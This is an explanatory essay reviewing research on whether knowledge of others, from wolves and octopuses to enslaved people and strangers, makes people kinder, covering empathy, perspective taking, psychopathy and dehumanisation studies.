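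The example also shows how little teaching might achieve. If knowledge does cause the 10-point difference, teaching the 20 hunters who know little would raise the number of hunters who like wolves from 28 to 30, while 62 of the other people like them. In the real data, even the most knowledgeable hunters in wolf areas were less favourable than the least knowledgeable members of the general public. Knowledge may not even cause the difference within each group, because people who love wolves read about them. *Public attitudes and the future of wolves Canis lupus in Sweden* (Heberlein and Ericsson, 2008) adds that people with strong feelings about wolves are the most likely to look for information and the least likely to change their minds, while those who could change their minds don't care enough to look for it.

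In 1976, 63% of Swedish hunters supported a free-ranging wolf population, compared with 51% of the public. By 2001, only 40% of hunters said they liked wolves, compared with 61% of the public. Heberlein and Ericsson think that the hunters of 1976 expected wolves to settle in the mountains and the northern reindeer country. Instead, the wolves settled in moose-hunting forests, where they eat moose and kill hunting dogs. Hunters probably knew at least as much about wolves in 2001 as in 1976, but wolves now threatened their hunting and their dogs.

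Other people's goodwill may be just as fragile. Heberlein and Ericsson report that support for bringing wolves back to the Adirondack Mountains in New York fell from 76% to 46% in a year, once there was a proposal to do it. They think this was mainly because local politicians presented the plan as outsiders telling residents what to do.

Later research broadly supports this account. *Living with wolves* (Barmoen, Bærum and Mathiesen, 2024) reviewed 137 surveys from around the world. Only ten tested whether knowledge was related to attitudes toward wolves. People who knew more were more positive in five of these and more negative in one, and the other four found no trend. Fear was more consistently related to attitudes, with fearful people more negative in nine of the ten surveys that tested it. Farmers tended to have the most negative attitudes, followed by hunters and other people living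 near wolves.

More experience of wolves does not seem to help either. *Direct experience and attitude change towards bears and wolves* (Eriksson, Sandström and Ericsson, 2015) compared Swedish surveys from 2004 and 2009. In the northern counties with many bears and wolves, the share of people who had seen a wild wolf rose from 13% to 18%, while the share who liked having wolves in Sweden fell from 61% to 56%. The two surveys had different respondents, so they can't show whether the people who saw a wolf were the ones who changed their minds. Glimpsing a wolf or finding its tracks is also not the same as knowing one as a zookeeper might.

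People's interests and identity may matter more than where they live. *Perspectives on wolves after their recolonization in Flanders, Belgium* (Vervaecke, Van Dessel and colleagues, 2025) found that 78% of hunters had a negative attitude to wolves, compared with 17% of other people. Attitudes to hunting alone accounted for 47% of the variation in people's views of wolves, and living in a wolf area for less than 1%. Vervaecke and colleagues recruited many respondents through hunting and conservation organisations, which probably made the divide look larger than it is in the population. In a survey of 10,000 people across the European Union, *Europeans support large carnivore recovery* found that rural and urban attitudes were very similar and that many people had no strong opinion.

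If hunters' interests are the obstacle, changing those interests may work better than giving them facts. Heberlein and Ericsson suggest letting hunters shoot a few wolves a year once there are enough wolves, because hunters have often become protectors of the species they hunt. *Changing the Tolerance of the Intolerant* (Olson and Goethlich, 2024) reports a survey in northern Wisconsin in which hunters and people with negative views of wolves were more likely than others to expect to become more tolerant under policies that allowed regulated killing. The survey measured only what people predicted about themselves, and such a policy might protect wolves as a species while hunters shoot individual ones.

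### Evidence that changed the law

Facts about animals have sometimes changed the law. When the United Kingdom left the European Union, it left a treaty that requires governments to pay full regard to the welfare of animals because they are sentient, meaning able to feel. In 2021 the British government introduced a bill to replace that requirement, but it covered only vertebrates. The government had also asked a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, at the London School of Economics, whether octopuses, crabs and their relatives can feel.

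Birch and his colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for eight kinds of evidence of sentience, such as whether an injured animal tends its wound, whether painkillers change its response to injury, and whether it will put up with something harmful for a large enough reward. They judged the evidence to be very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. The government then added octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and their relatives to the bill, which became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

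Here new evidence did come before better legal protection, but Britain already had a norm that made the evidence matter. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 makes it an offence to cause protected animals unnecessary suffering. It covers vertebrates and lets ministers extend protection to invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can feel pain or suffer. Parliament had therefore already accepted that an animal's suffering is a reason not to harm it, and the open question was which animals can suffer. In a country without that norm, officials could have accepted all the findings of the same review and still seen no reason to change anything.

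The 2022 Act also required very little sacrifice. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. When the government extended the law to crabs and octopuses, it said this would not directly affect fishing or restaurants. Cooks could still boil lobsters alive, although Birch's team had recommended banning this wherever a practical alternative exists. In its December 2025 animal welfare strategy for England, the government said that boiling them alive was not acceptable and promised guidance on other methods.

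Birch's team also concluded that nobody could farm octopuses to a high standard of welfare. In 2024 Washington State and California banned octopus farming, and California also banned the sale of farmed octopus. California's law describes octopuses as intelligent animals that feel pain, stress and fear. But neither state had any commercial octopus farms, and people there can still buy octopuses caught in the wild.

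Few legislators would deny that pigs feel pain, stress and fear too, but evidence about pigs has not led either state to ban pig farming. A ban would take away a food that most voters eat. People sometimes accept a smaller sacrifice. In 2018 about 63% of California's voters backed Proposition 12, which banned the sale of pork from farms that keep sows in spaces too small to turn around in, despite opponents' warnings that it would raise pork prices. The law gave sows more room but still allows farmers to send them to slaughter.

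## Are those who read other minds well kinder?

Mind-reading is the ability to tell what another being thinks or feels, such as whether a sow is frightened or hungry. It seems more likely to make people kind than knowing general facts about pigs, because someone who is good at it notices suffering as it happens. People can still help animals without this skill. For example, a Californian can vote to give sows more room without being able to read a sow's feelings.

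In daily life, though, mind-reading usually comes with shared feeling and empathic concern. When a girl comes home in tears after a fight with a friend, her father probably guesses what happened, feels some of her hurt and wants to cheer her up. Researchers have to measure these three responses separately to find out what makes him comfort her.

### Measuring the parts of empathy

Tests of mind-reading have right answers. In one test that Eyal and colleagues used, people look at 36 photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each photograph, they choose which of four words, such as "ashamed" or "alarmed", describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

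Questions about feelings have no right answers, so most researchers ask people how sympathetic or upset they feel. Sympathy (also called empathic concern) and distress can lead to different behaviour. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, point out that someone who is upset by another's pain wants to stop feeling bad, and can do so by helping or by walking away. Walking away doesn't satisfy empathic concern, because it leaves the other person no better off.

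Other researchers use questionnaires about people's general habits. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index measures empathic concern by asking whether people feel protective towards someone who is being taken advantage of. It also asks whether they try to understand their friends by imagining how things look to them, which psychologists call perspective taking. This second question measures how often people try to read minds, not how well they do it.

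Self-reported concern for others predicts kindness better than self-reported perspective taking. In *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, people who scored higher on empathic concern reported more compassion in daily life (r = 0.37), and the link with perspective taking was weaker (r = 0.22). *Perspective-taking with affected others to promote climate change mitigation* reports that people with more empathic concern were more willing to sign a petition, support climate policies and donate money. People who said they often took others' perspectives were more willing to sign and to support policies, but no more willing to donate, the only one of the three actions that directly cost money. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only a hint that perspective taking does less when kindness requires a sacrifice.

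### Boys who know and boys who care

If mind-reading produced concern, people who lack concern should be poor mind-readers. Jones, Happé and colleagues tested this in *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010) with 96 boys aged 9 to 16 from English schools. Teachers had rated 21 as both badly behaved and callous, which the researchers called psychopathic tendencies. Another 23 behaved badly but were not especially callous, 21 had a diagnosis of autism, and 31 formed a comparison group.

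To measure mind-reading, the researchers told each boy a story about a boy and a girl who have some chocolate to share. The boy in the story hides it in his bag while the girl is out of sight, but she secretly watches him through a window. Participants had to work out where the boy thinks the girl will look for the chocolate. They also described what happened in four cartoons in which two triangles move as if, for example, one were tricking the other.

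To measure caring, the researchers asked the boys to imagine hurting another boy, either in retaliation or to get something they wanted, and to rate how much they would care that they had made him feel bad. The boys also rated how much fear, guilt and other emotions they would feel in situations such as making a quiet girl cry.

| Average score | Psychopathic tendencies | Autism | Other conduct problems | Comparison |
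|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate story (out of 14) | 14.0 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| Seeing intentions in the cartoons (out of 20) | 12.3 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 13.8 |
| Own fear (1 to 4) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Own guilt (1 to 4) | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Boys with psychopathic tendencies all got full marks on the chocolate story. But when they imagined hurting someone to get what they wanted, they said they would care less than comparison boys about the victim's feelings and more about being the boss. They also expected to feel less fear. The differences in guilt could be due to chance. Autistic boys did worse than comparison boys on both mind-reading tests but reported about as much concern for the victim.

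It isn't surprising that the callous boys cared less, since the researchers chose them partly for their callousness. It's more informative that they seemed to read minds normally, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone did well on the chocolate story, so it could hardly reveal a difference. On the cartoons, boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 0.6 SD below the comparison boys, closer to the autistic boys than to the comparison group. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but a study with groups this small could easily have missed a real one. The callous boys also had a lower average IQ (87, compared with 100), which may explain part of the gap.

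Research on adults also gives some support to the idea that reading minds well is separate from caring about others. *Social cognition in aggressive offenders* compared people with a history of aggression with a control group. Across both groups, people who scored higher on one aggression questionnaire tended to report less shared feeling (r = -0.34) and less compassion (r = -0.36), but were about as good at reading minds (r = 0.09). With a second questionnaire, the link with compassion was weaker (r = -0.13) and could be due to chance.

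However, people with psychopathy probably do not read other minds well in every respect. A review, *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, describes them as able to work out what others think but apparently poor at recognising fear and sadness. *Implicit intervention approach for empathy* mentions a study of people with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy. They had less empathic concern than typical people, and their own viewpoint interfered more when they judged what someone else could see.

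Callous people may therefore be unkind partly because they don't notice that others are afraid, which would fit the view that knowledge produces kindness. But the stories that Jones and colleagues used stated what the other person felt, so the boys didn't have to notice it. Boys with psychopathic tendencies still said they would care less.

Once the autistic boys knew how the victim in the stories felt, they cared about as much as other boys did. So people can be poor at reading minds without lacking concern, although a boy who doesn't notice that his friend is sad has no reason to comfort him.

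Later findings on autism are more mixed. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* reports that studies have consistently found weaker mind-reading in autistic people, while results for emotional empathy conflict. *Distinct empathy profiles in autism and social anxiety* (2025) found the reverse of the 2010 pattern on some measures. Autistic participants reported less empathic concern than the control group but scored normally on the test with photographs of eyes. They also reported more distress at others' suffering, so they were not indifferent to it. The evidence that understanding others is separate from caring about them is therefore stronger for psychopathy than for autism.

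### Children, bullies and aggression

Children who are better at reading other minds tend to be kinder. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kana Imuta and colleagues, summarised in *Prosocial Behavior in Toddlerhood*, combined 76 studies of children aged 2 to 12 and found that better mind-readers helped, shared and cooperated more, with an average correlation of about r = 0.19.

It isn't clear whether reading other minds well makes people kinder or the reverse. *Theory of Mind and Young Children's Behaviour* points out that helpful children may have richer social lives, which give them more practice at understanding people. It found a link for girls but not for boys, whereas an earlier study found one only for boys. Contradictions like this often arise by chance when researchers divide a small sample into groups.

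The link may also change with age. In *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, a stranger asked children and adolescents to do an extra task and made it clear they could refuse. Among children, the better mind-readers helped more, but among adolescents they helped less. Perhaps the adolescents who understood the stranger best realised that nobody would mind if they said no.

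In 1999 Jon Sutton and colleagues gave 193 English children aged 7 to 10 stories that tested whether they understood what the characters thought and felt. The children who led bullying scored higher than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. Many psychologists used to think that bullies lacked social understanding, but the result makes sense, because a ringleader has to know which insult will hurt and who will laugh at it.

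But bullies in general aren't especially good at mind-reading. Sania Shakoor and colleagues tested 2,232 British twins at age 5 and checked in early adolescence which of them had become involved in bullying. The future bullies had been slightly worse at mind-reading than uninvolved children (by about 0.25 SD), and so had the future victims. Some children may bully because they misread others as hostile, while a few ringleaders bully skilfully. Sutton's study measured children's roles and mind-reading at the same time, so the ringleaders may also have learned about people by leading a group of bullies.

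The kind of aggression may matter too. In *Normative Beliefs and Aggression*, people who used rumours or exclusion to get what they wanted had slightly higher empathy scores than others (r = 0.20), while those who used physical force had lower ones (r = -0.25). Hurting someone through her friendships requires some understanding of those friendships. But *Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents* found that adolescents who used aggression to get what they wanted scored lower on both mind-reading and shared feeling, so the first result may not hold generally.

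Even empathy as a whole poorly predicts who will hurt others. In 2014, David Vachon and colleagues combined the research on empathy and aggression and found an average correlation of only -0.11. Questionnaires may measure empathy badly, since cruel people can describe themselves as caring. But the weak link is also a reason not to assume that shared feeling will restrain people where mind-reading doesn't.

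Most of these findings can be explained if mind-reading helps people do whatever they already want to do. Most children wish others well, so those who understand people better are better at helping, and the overall correlation is positive. Suppose 80 in 100 children wish others well, and good mind-reading raises their chance of helping by 25 percentage points but has no effect on the other 20 children. Overall, good mind-readers would be 20 points more likely to help, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2. That is roughly what Imuta and colleagues found, even though mind-reading doesn't make any child in this example care more about others.

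However, the same correlation would appear if understanding others made some children care about them. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to change how people think about someone else's mind and see whether their concern changes.

### Does imagining how someone feels raise concern?

The American psychologist Daniel Batson often used written instructions to get people to take another person's perspective. In a 1997 experiment, he and his colleagues played people a radio interview with someone in serious need. They asked some listeners to imagine how the person felt, others to imagine how they would feel in that situation, and others to stay objective and detached. Both groups asked to imagine feelings felt more empathic concern than the detached group. *Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions* adds that those who imagined themselves in the situation also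 felt more distress themselves.

In nine experiments that Batson and his colleagues published between 1982 and 2001, people who imagined another person's feelings reported 0.55 to 1.51 standard deviations more concern than people who stayed detached. These effects were large by the standards of social psychology. Many psychologists concluded that perspective taking creates concern.

But comparing people told to imagine another person's feelings with people told to stay detached can't show which instruction made the difference. Imagining may have raised concern above its usual level, detachment may have lowered it, or both (McCullough, 2019, *Empathy*). Researchers need a third group that listens without instructions. McCullough, McAuliffe and colleagues therefore gathered 177 comparisons from 85 papers, including experiments with such a group. Staying detached lowered concern, but imagining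 the other person's feelings did not significantly raise it above what people felt without instructions. Most of their corrections for selective publication gave the same result.

In an earlier experiment that McAuliffe and colleagues had planned in advance, listeners given no instructions rated their concern at 5.67 out of 7, on average. Those who tried to stay detached averaged 5.07, about half a standard deviation lower, so they still felt a good deal of sympathy.

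These results suggest that most people already care when they learn that someone is suffering, at least under the conditions researchers usually create. Participants were mostly students. In the experiments that first linked concern to altruism, they typically heard about a single victim from their own group. McAuliffe and colleagues note that people often seem to avoid feeling concern when helping would require a large sacrifice. Researchers had also not compared enough kinds of victim to show whether imagining works better when the victim is an outsider.

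The detached listeners heard the same interview about the person's troubles as everyone else but felt less concern. The same knowledge of someone's suffering can therefore produce more or less concern, depending on how the listener attends to it. A surgeon may need to reduce her concern in this way to operate steadily. Someone who wants to keep doing harm could use the same method, though these experiments don't show how long it works.

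A longer exercise may have more effect than an instruction. In *Good reasons for bad behavior*, researchers randomly assigned people to read a story about a fictitious pregnant woman, write one about her, or write about something else. Average concern rose from 28 to 42 among readers and from 26 to 42 among those who wrote about her, but only from 29 to 31 in the third group. Those who wrote about her presumably had to invent most of the story, so people's concern can rise when they spend time on someone's point of view, even if they learn nothing true about that person.

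Few of these experiments test how people treat others. In one that does, by Batson and colleagues, people assigned themselves or someone else to the better of two tasks. People who imagined themselves in the other person's place were no more likely to give the better task away than people given no instructions. People who imagined how the other person felt gave it away more often and felt more empathic concern. So thinking about another mind can lead people to give up a small advantage, depending on how they think about it.

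### Imagining is not the same as knowing

Across 15 experiments by Eyal and colleagues in which people judged strangers' emotions, smiles or truthfulness, those who took the strangers' perspective were 0.26 SD less accurate than participants without instructions. When the researchers described their tests to 336 people, about two thirds predicted that those who took the other person's perspective would be more accurate.

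Perspective taking did make people slightly less self-centred. In a story where a girl goes out and her sister moves her violin, they were less likely to assume that the girl would know where it was. But people can avoid this mistake and still not know what someone else is thinking, and they have little to go on when that person is a stranger.

Nine further experiments, some with couples and friends, also found no benefit from perspective taking. Eyal and colleagues then had one member of each of 104 couples predict how the other would answer 20 questions about opinions. Without instructions, people got 4.9 answers exactly right on average. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a typical day in their partner's life got 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who used the five minutes to ask their partner the questions got 8.6, even though they had to turn spoken answers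 into numbers from memory. The groups barely differed in how well they thought they had done, and most people believed they had got more than 12 right.

When the instruction experiments ask people to take someone's perspective, they change people's attention and effort but may not give them any accurate knowledge. The small effect of imagining on concern is therefore weak evidence that accurate mind-reading has little effect. People who feel they have understood someone may also have only a vivid but mistaken picture, without realizing it.

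### Considering a rival's point of view

If people use mind-reading to serve the aims they already have, thinking about another person's mind should do the most harm when they are competing with that person. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) tested this in *When perspective taking increases taking*, using experiments on sharing scarce resources. In one, people in a cookie-baking contest had to divide some high-quality chocolate chips. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, those who first considered what would be fair for the others named a smaller fair share for themselves than people who had thought only about themselves, but then took more chips.

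People who considered their rivals' point of view spoke more fairly but acted more selfishly. Epley and colleagues think they expected their rivals to be greedy and took more so as not to lose out. The effect was weaker when the situation encouraged cooperation.

In *Be Mindwise*, Epley describes another of their experiments, based on overfishing in the North Atlantic. Four people, each representing a fishing group, spent 25 minutes discussing how to keep enough cod in the sea, and then decided how much to catch. Some first considered what each of the others would think was fair. They trusted the others less and planned to catch more, and their fish stocks collapsed fastest.

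Considering other people can cause trouble even within a team. Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) argue that someone who believes she did most of the work may feel more unfairly treated when she thinks about how little her colleagues contributed.

Jason Pierce and colleagues compared competition and cooperation in *From Glue to Gasoline* (2013). In one of their experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, 70 business students recalled someone they had competed or cooperated with and imagined negotiating with that person. Some thought about their own approach, and others about the tactics the other person would use. Among students who had recalled a competitor, those who thought about the other person's tactics were more willing to use unethical tactics themselves. There was no such difference among students who had recalled a partner.

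In the second experiment, 233 students did a similar exercise and then had four minutes to solve four anagrams, two of which had no solution. Anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Students who had imagined a competitor's tactics were more likely to lie than those who had imagined a partner's, although the anagrams had nothing to do with either person.

The same mental exercise therefore had different effects depending on the relationship, as we would expect if people use mind-reading to pursue aims they already have. But this evidence is limited. The 70 students were divided among four groups, which leaves fewer than 20 per group. The two teams also used different tasks, so neither repeated the other's experiments. Finally, Pierce and colleagues asked students to imagine someone's negotiating tactics, and a competitor's tactics are mostly threats. The students might have behaved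 better if they had been asked to imagine what the competitor feared or hoped for.

But people who read other minds well might not be kinder. McAuliffe and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to feel pleasure than concern at the suffering of someone from a rival group. If someone wants a rival to suffer, accurate mind-reading would only confirm that the rival is suffering. Jones and colleagues worry that teaching boys with psychopathic tendencies to recognise emotions may only make them better at manipulating their victims.

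Understanding a rival can also help both sides. Eyal and colleagues mention negotiations in which perspective taking improved the outcome for everyone, because neither side could do well by thinking only of itself. A buyer who realises that the seller cares more about a quick sale than a high price can offer a quick sale in exchange for a lower price. She has reason to do this even if she doesn't care about the seller, because she needs his agreement.

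In the fishing experiment, too, part of the problem was that people misjudged each other. Epley says fishermen tend to think others are more selfish than they are, and imagining the others' views made this mistake more harmful. Accurate knowledge might have led them to trust each other and catch less. But catching less isn't necessarily kind, since a fisherman may do it only so that there will be cod next year.

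## Can people know others well and still mistreat them?

The four people in Epley's fishing experiment talked for 25 minutes, while slaveholders and the people they enslaved often lived in the same house for decades. In the American South, enslaved women cooked for their owners, nursed them through illness and raised their children, and a boy might inherit the woman who had brought him up. Many owners knew these women's habits and griefs and said they were fond of the women, but many also sold them or their children to pay a debt.

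People can even treat someone worse as they get to know them. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist, described such a case in his 1845 autobiography. When he arrived in Baltimore as a boy, his new mistress, Sophia Auld, had never had a slave under her control. She was kind to him and began to teach him to read. Her husband told her to stop, saying that a slave who could read would be no use as a slave. She came to oppose Douglass's reading more fiercely than her husband did, and would rush at him to snatch away a newspaper. By then she knew him much better than when he arrived. Douglass blamed the power she held over him. This is only one person's account, but he was well placed to see the change.

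### Affection that leaves power untouched

Under apartheid, the system of white rule and racial separation in South Africa, many white families employed a black woman to cook, clean and look after their children. In interviews from the late 1970s, domestic workers described low wages, disrespect and hours so long that they had almost no family life. *Moving Dirt*, a study of domestic work in colonial South Africa and the Middle East, describes how exploitation and hostility sometimes existed alongside hospitality and intimacy.

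Durrheim, Jacobs and Dixon, in *Explaining the paradoxical effects of intergroup contact*, call such relations paternalistic, meaning that there is affection but it doesn't change who holds power. For example, an employer may give her maid old clothes and pay for the maid's daughter to go to school, but still decide alone what the wage is and when the working day ends. If the maid answers back, the employer can stop paying the school fees but can't take away a legal right. In 1995 South Africa extended its main labour law to domestic workers, which gave them the right to join a union whether or not their employers learned anything new about them.

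The employers needed little insight to see that a woman who slept in the back yard six nights a week missed her children. But power can limit knowledge as well as kindness, and in other ways the employers probably often didn't know these women well. A maid who depends on her employer's goodwill has good reason to smile and keep her opinions to herself, so the employer may know how she irons a shirt but not what she thinks of her wages.

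Friendly relations may also weaken the pressure for better treatment. Durrheim and colleagues mention research in which disadvantaged people who had contact with an advantaged group became less prejudiced against it, but also less motivated to challenge inequality. *A paradox of integration?*, by Dixon, Durrheim and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 596 people in which black South Africans who reported more harmonious contact with other races perceived less racial discrimination. Perhaps pleasant contact made discrimination harder to notice, but people who had met less discrimination would also tend to describe their contact as harmonious. A single survey can't separate these two explanations.

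Friendship between people with the same legal rights can have similar limits. In *Some of My Best Friends Are Black*, Jackman and Crane (1986) found that having black friends made no more difference to white Americans' racial attitudes than having black acquaintances, and neither made much. Such contact hardly affected their views on racial policy. Even among white people with both good friends and acquaintances who were black, between two thirds and three quarters opposed greater government efforts to promote racial equality. The results did support Allport's condition of equal status, but Jackman and Crane thought that equal standing in other respects only offset the lower status attached to race and did not make the friends equals.

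Opposing a policy isn't the same as mistreating a friend, and some of these people may have distrusted all government programmes. Still, we would expect this finding if liking individuals from another group is largely separate from being willing to give up one's own group's advantages. A white man could enjoy his black colleague's company and still vote against a programme that might help the colleague's children compete with his own.

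### Must the victim seem less than human?

Someone who thinks knowledge improves treatment could reply that slaveholders lacked the most important fact, because they didn't see the people they owned as fully human. On this common view, cruelty often comes from failing to recognise that victims are fellow human beings, and people who do recognise this would find it hard to mistreat them. In *Humanism*, the philosopher Kate Manne (2016) calls this view "humanism" and collects examples of it before criticising it.

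The philosopher Raimond Gaita describes a woman who has recently lost a child and is watching a documentary about the Vietnam War. When a Vietnamese mother starts to speak about her own dead child, the woman leans forward, then leans back and says, "But it is different for them. They can simply have more." She knows what happened to the mother but doesn't believe that the mother's grief can be as deep as hers.

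Another is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who drifts down a river on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck hides Jim from slave hunters even though he believes he ought to hand him over. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck has gradually come to see Jim as a person by talking with him about his hopes and fears. If so, getting to know Jim made Huck treat him better. But Huck, who is also a runaway, doesn't own Jim and loses little by protecting him, while Sophia Auld would have had to give up being a slaveholder.

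Manne replies that recognising someone as a person makes both friendly and hostile feelings possible. A person can be a friend or spouse, but also a rival, usurper or traitor, whereas people don't feel betrayed by rats. In 2014 Elliot Rodger killed six people in Isla Vista, California, after planning revenge on women who had ignored him. He was enraged because he knew that women could choose whom to love and had not chosen him. Manne also points out that soldiers and militias often commit mass rape of women during genocides, which suggests that they see their victims as human even when propaganda portrays them as less than human.

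Manne accepts that dehumanisation happens but denies that it explains as much cruelty as people think. In another article, she traces cruelty to women to three other beliefs: that certain women have done wrong, that certain men are entitled to them, and that women who threaten those men don't matter. The last belief shows a lack of moral concern, but a man can hold it while knowing perfectly well what women feel.

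The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a similar case in his New Yorker essay *The Root of All Cruelty?* (2017). He draws on *Virtuous Violence*, in which the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that violent people often believe they are doing right. Humiliation is especially hard to explain if the perpetrators think their victim has no mind. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, crowds in Vienna forced Jews to scrub the pavements on their hands and knees and jeered at them. This would have made no sense unless the crowds believed that Jews could feel shame. Someone who really saw another person as an insect would be indifferent to that person's suffering and have no reason to add to it.

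### Harm for money and harm as punishment

If this is right, seeing a victim as having less of a mind should make people more willing to harm the victim for gain, but not more willing to inflict harm they think the victim deserves. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested this in five online experiments, reported in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. They asked participants how capable victims were of planning, feeling pain, and feeling emotions such as love and anger, and treated low ratings as dehumanisation.

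The first two experiments were surveys. In the first, the less mind people saw in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals (r = -0.39). Their approval of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers was unrelated to how much mind they saw in those targets (r = -0.01). The second survey asked 101 people about drone strikes. Those who saw less mind in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept strikes that also killed civilians (r = -0.34), but support for killing terrorists was not clearly related to how much mind people saw in them (r = 0.11).

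In the third experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some would earn $2 million for it, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. Half of the participants read only that he was a man. The rest read that he was John, aged 29, with brown hair and brown eyes, ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. On a seven-point scale, willingness to break his thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the nameless man and 3.90 for John, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When the aim was punishment, the averages were 4.04 and 4.13, a difference that chance could easily produce.

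The experiment is better evidence about personal details than about dehumanisation, because calling someone "a man" hardly denies that he is human. People were less willing to hurt John for gain when they were told his name and a few traits, even though none of these was a reason to spare him. This is some evidence that knowledge restrains people, as one might hope. But the details did not visibly reduce people's willingness to hurt John when he seemed to deserve it.

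The contrast between the two motives is less certain than the averages suggest, because it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.086). In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues repeated one finding from the original paper with 855 people, compared with 182 in the first study. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, records the result as a success. The team tested only one finding from each paper, so this result doesn't confirm the original paper's other findings.

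The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether planning to hurt someone changes how much mind people see in him. Some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or to punish him for being evil and enjoying other people's suffering. Others read about the same stranger without imagining any harm. The table shows how much mind participants saw in him, on a scale from 1 to 5.

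| | Ordinary stranger, harm for $10 | Evil stranger, harm as punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, no harm imagined | 4.46 | 3.78 |
| Awake, harm imagined | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Asleep, no harm imagined | 2.85 | 2.98 |
| Asleep, harm imagined | 2.99 | 3.60 |

People who imagined hurting an ordinary waking stranger for money saw less mind in him, much as meat-eaters saw slightly less mind in an animal bound for slaughter. People who imagined punishing an evil man in his sleep saw more mind in him. Rai and colleagues think the people imagining the punishment wanted a victim who could understand what was happening to him and why. The other two differences could be due to chance. So a motive for harming someone can lead people to see either less or more mind in him.

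Research on criminal punishment supports the same conclusion. Earlier studies found that people wanted harsher sentences for criminals they saw as lacking human qualities such as refinement, rationality and morality. But these are also good qualities, so saying that someone lacks them may just express dislike. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (Brennan, Enock and Over, 2024) reports six large studies planned in advance. They found the same link, but the paper concludes that it came from thinking badly of criminals rather than from thinking them less human.

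No participant hurt anyone in these studies. Rai and colleagues paid each person 25 cents to answer questions about imaginary cases. Real killers may also want both loot and revenge. Rai and colleagues think dehumanising propaganda may still do harm. They suggest that the main effect of the Nazis comparing Jews to rats may have been to make ordinary Germans care less about what officials were doing, rather than to make the officials hate more.

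### Human and subhuman at once

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith has long defended the older view. In *Real Dehumanization*, Smith (2025) agrees with Manne that people who dehumanise others can't help seeing them as human. But people also defer to experts, even against their own senses, as when they accept a physicist's word that a solid chair is mostly empty space. When people they regard as authorities tell them that some group isn't really human, they may come to believe it while still seeing the group's members as human. Smith compares the result to a werewolf, which is more horrifying than a wolf because it is partly human. On this account, a man in the Vienna crowd could enjoy humiliating his neighbour because he saw him as human, and later accept the neighbour's murder because he also saw him as something lower.

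Smith thinks people are normally reluctant to kill one another, and that dehumanisation helps them overcome this reluctance. He rejects defining dehumanisation as seeing people as mindless, since the Nazis believed that Jews were cunning enough to plot world domination. He defines it as thinking of people as creatures with less value in themselves than human beings, so the experiments on thumbs and pinpricks may not test his theory. He also thinks the most violent kind of dehumanisation mainly targets men. At least 97% of the more than 4,000 people lynched in the southern United States were African American men. If he is right about whom it targets, the mass rape of women is weaker evidence against him than Manne supposes.

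Smith's theory is hard to refute because it fits both perpetrators who treat their victims as people and those who treat them as vermin. He relies on what perpetrators and victims have said, and argues that critics dismiss this testimony mainly because they find it strange that someone could see victims as both. He is right that people can hold contradictory beliefs. But a perpetrator who calls his victims rats may be describing what he sees, or he may be insulting people who he knows will understand the insult.

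Ng (2021), in *Humanism*, defends humanism against Manne but also criticises Smith for making dehumanisation too psychological. Ng focuses on how the idea of a shared humanity helps people recognise and criticise injustice, which it can do whatever the perpetrator was thinking.

Manne and Smith agree that perpetrators can recognise their victims as human and still be cruel to them, so their dispute matters less to whether knowledge improves treatment than it first seems to. They disagree about whether such cruelty requires a second, false belief that weakens the effect of this recognition. If Smith is right, correcting the false belief might save lives, although what the perpetrator saw for himself was not enough to correct it. If Manne is right, a perpetrator may have no relevant false belief about his victims' minds, only a conviction that they deserve to suffer or that their suffering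 doesn't count.

### Knowing how a patient's brain works

People can also understand others as mechanisms, by learning about their genes and brain chemistry. In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) tested how this affects people whose job is to help. They recruited 132 mental health clinicians in the United States for a first study and 105 for a second, including psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. Each clinician read about four fictitious patients. In the first study, two had schizophrenia and two had social phobia. In the second, two had depression and two had obsessive-compulsive disorder. For each disorder, the text explained one patient's symptoms by genes and the brain, and the other's by events in the patient's life.

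Clinicians then rated how well words such as "warm" and "compassionate" described their feelings towards each patient, as a measure of empathic concern. In both studies clinicians felt less concern after reading the biological explanation, whether or not they were medical doctors. In a third study, 106 clinicians read explanations with four causes of one kind and one of the other, and they again felt less concern when most of the causes were biological. The average gaps in the three studies were about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. As with the ratings of animals bound for slaughter, these figures probably overstate the gap, because each clinician rated both kinds of patient.

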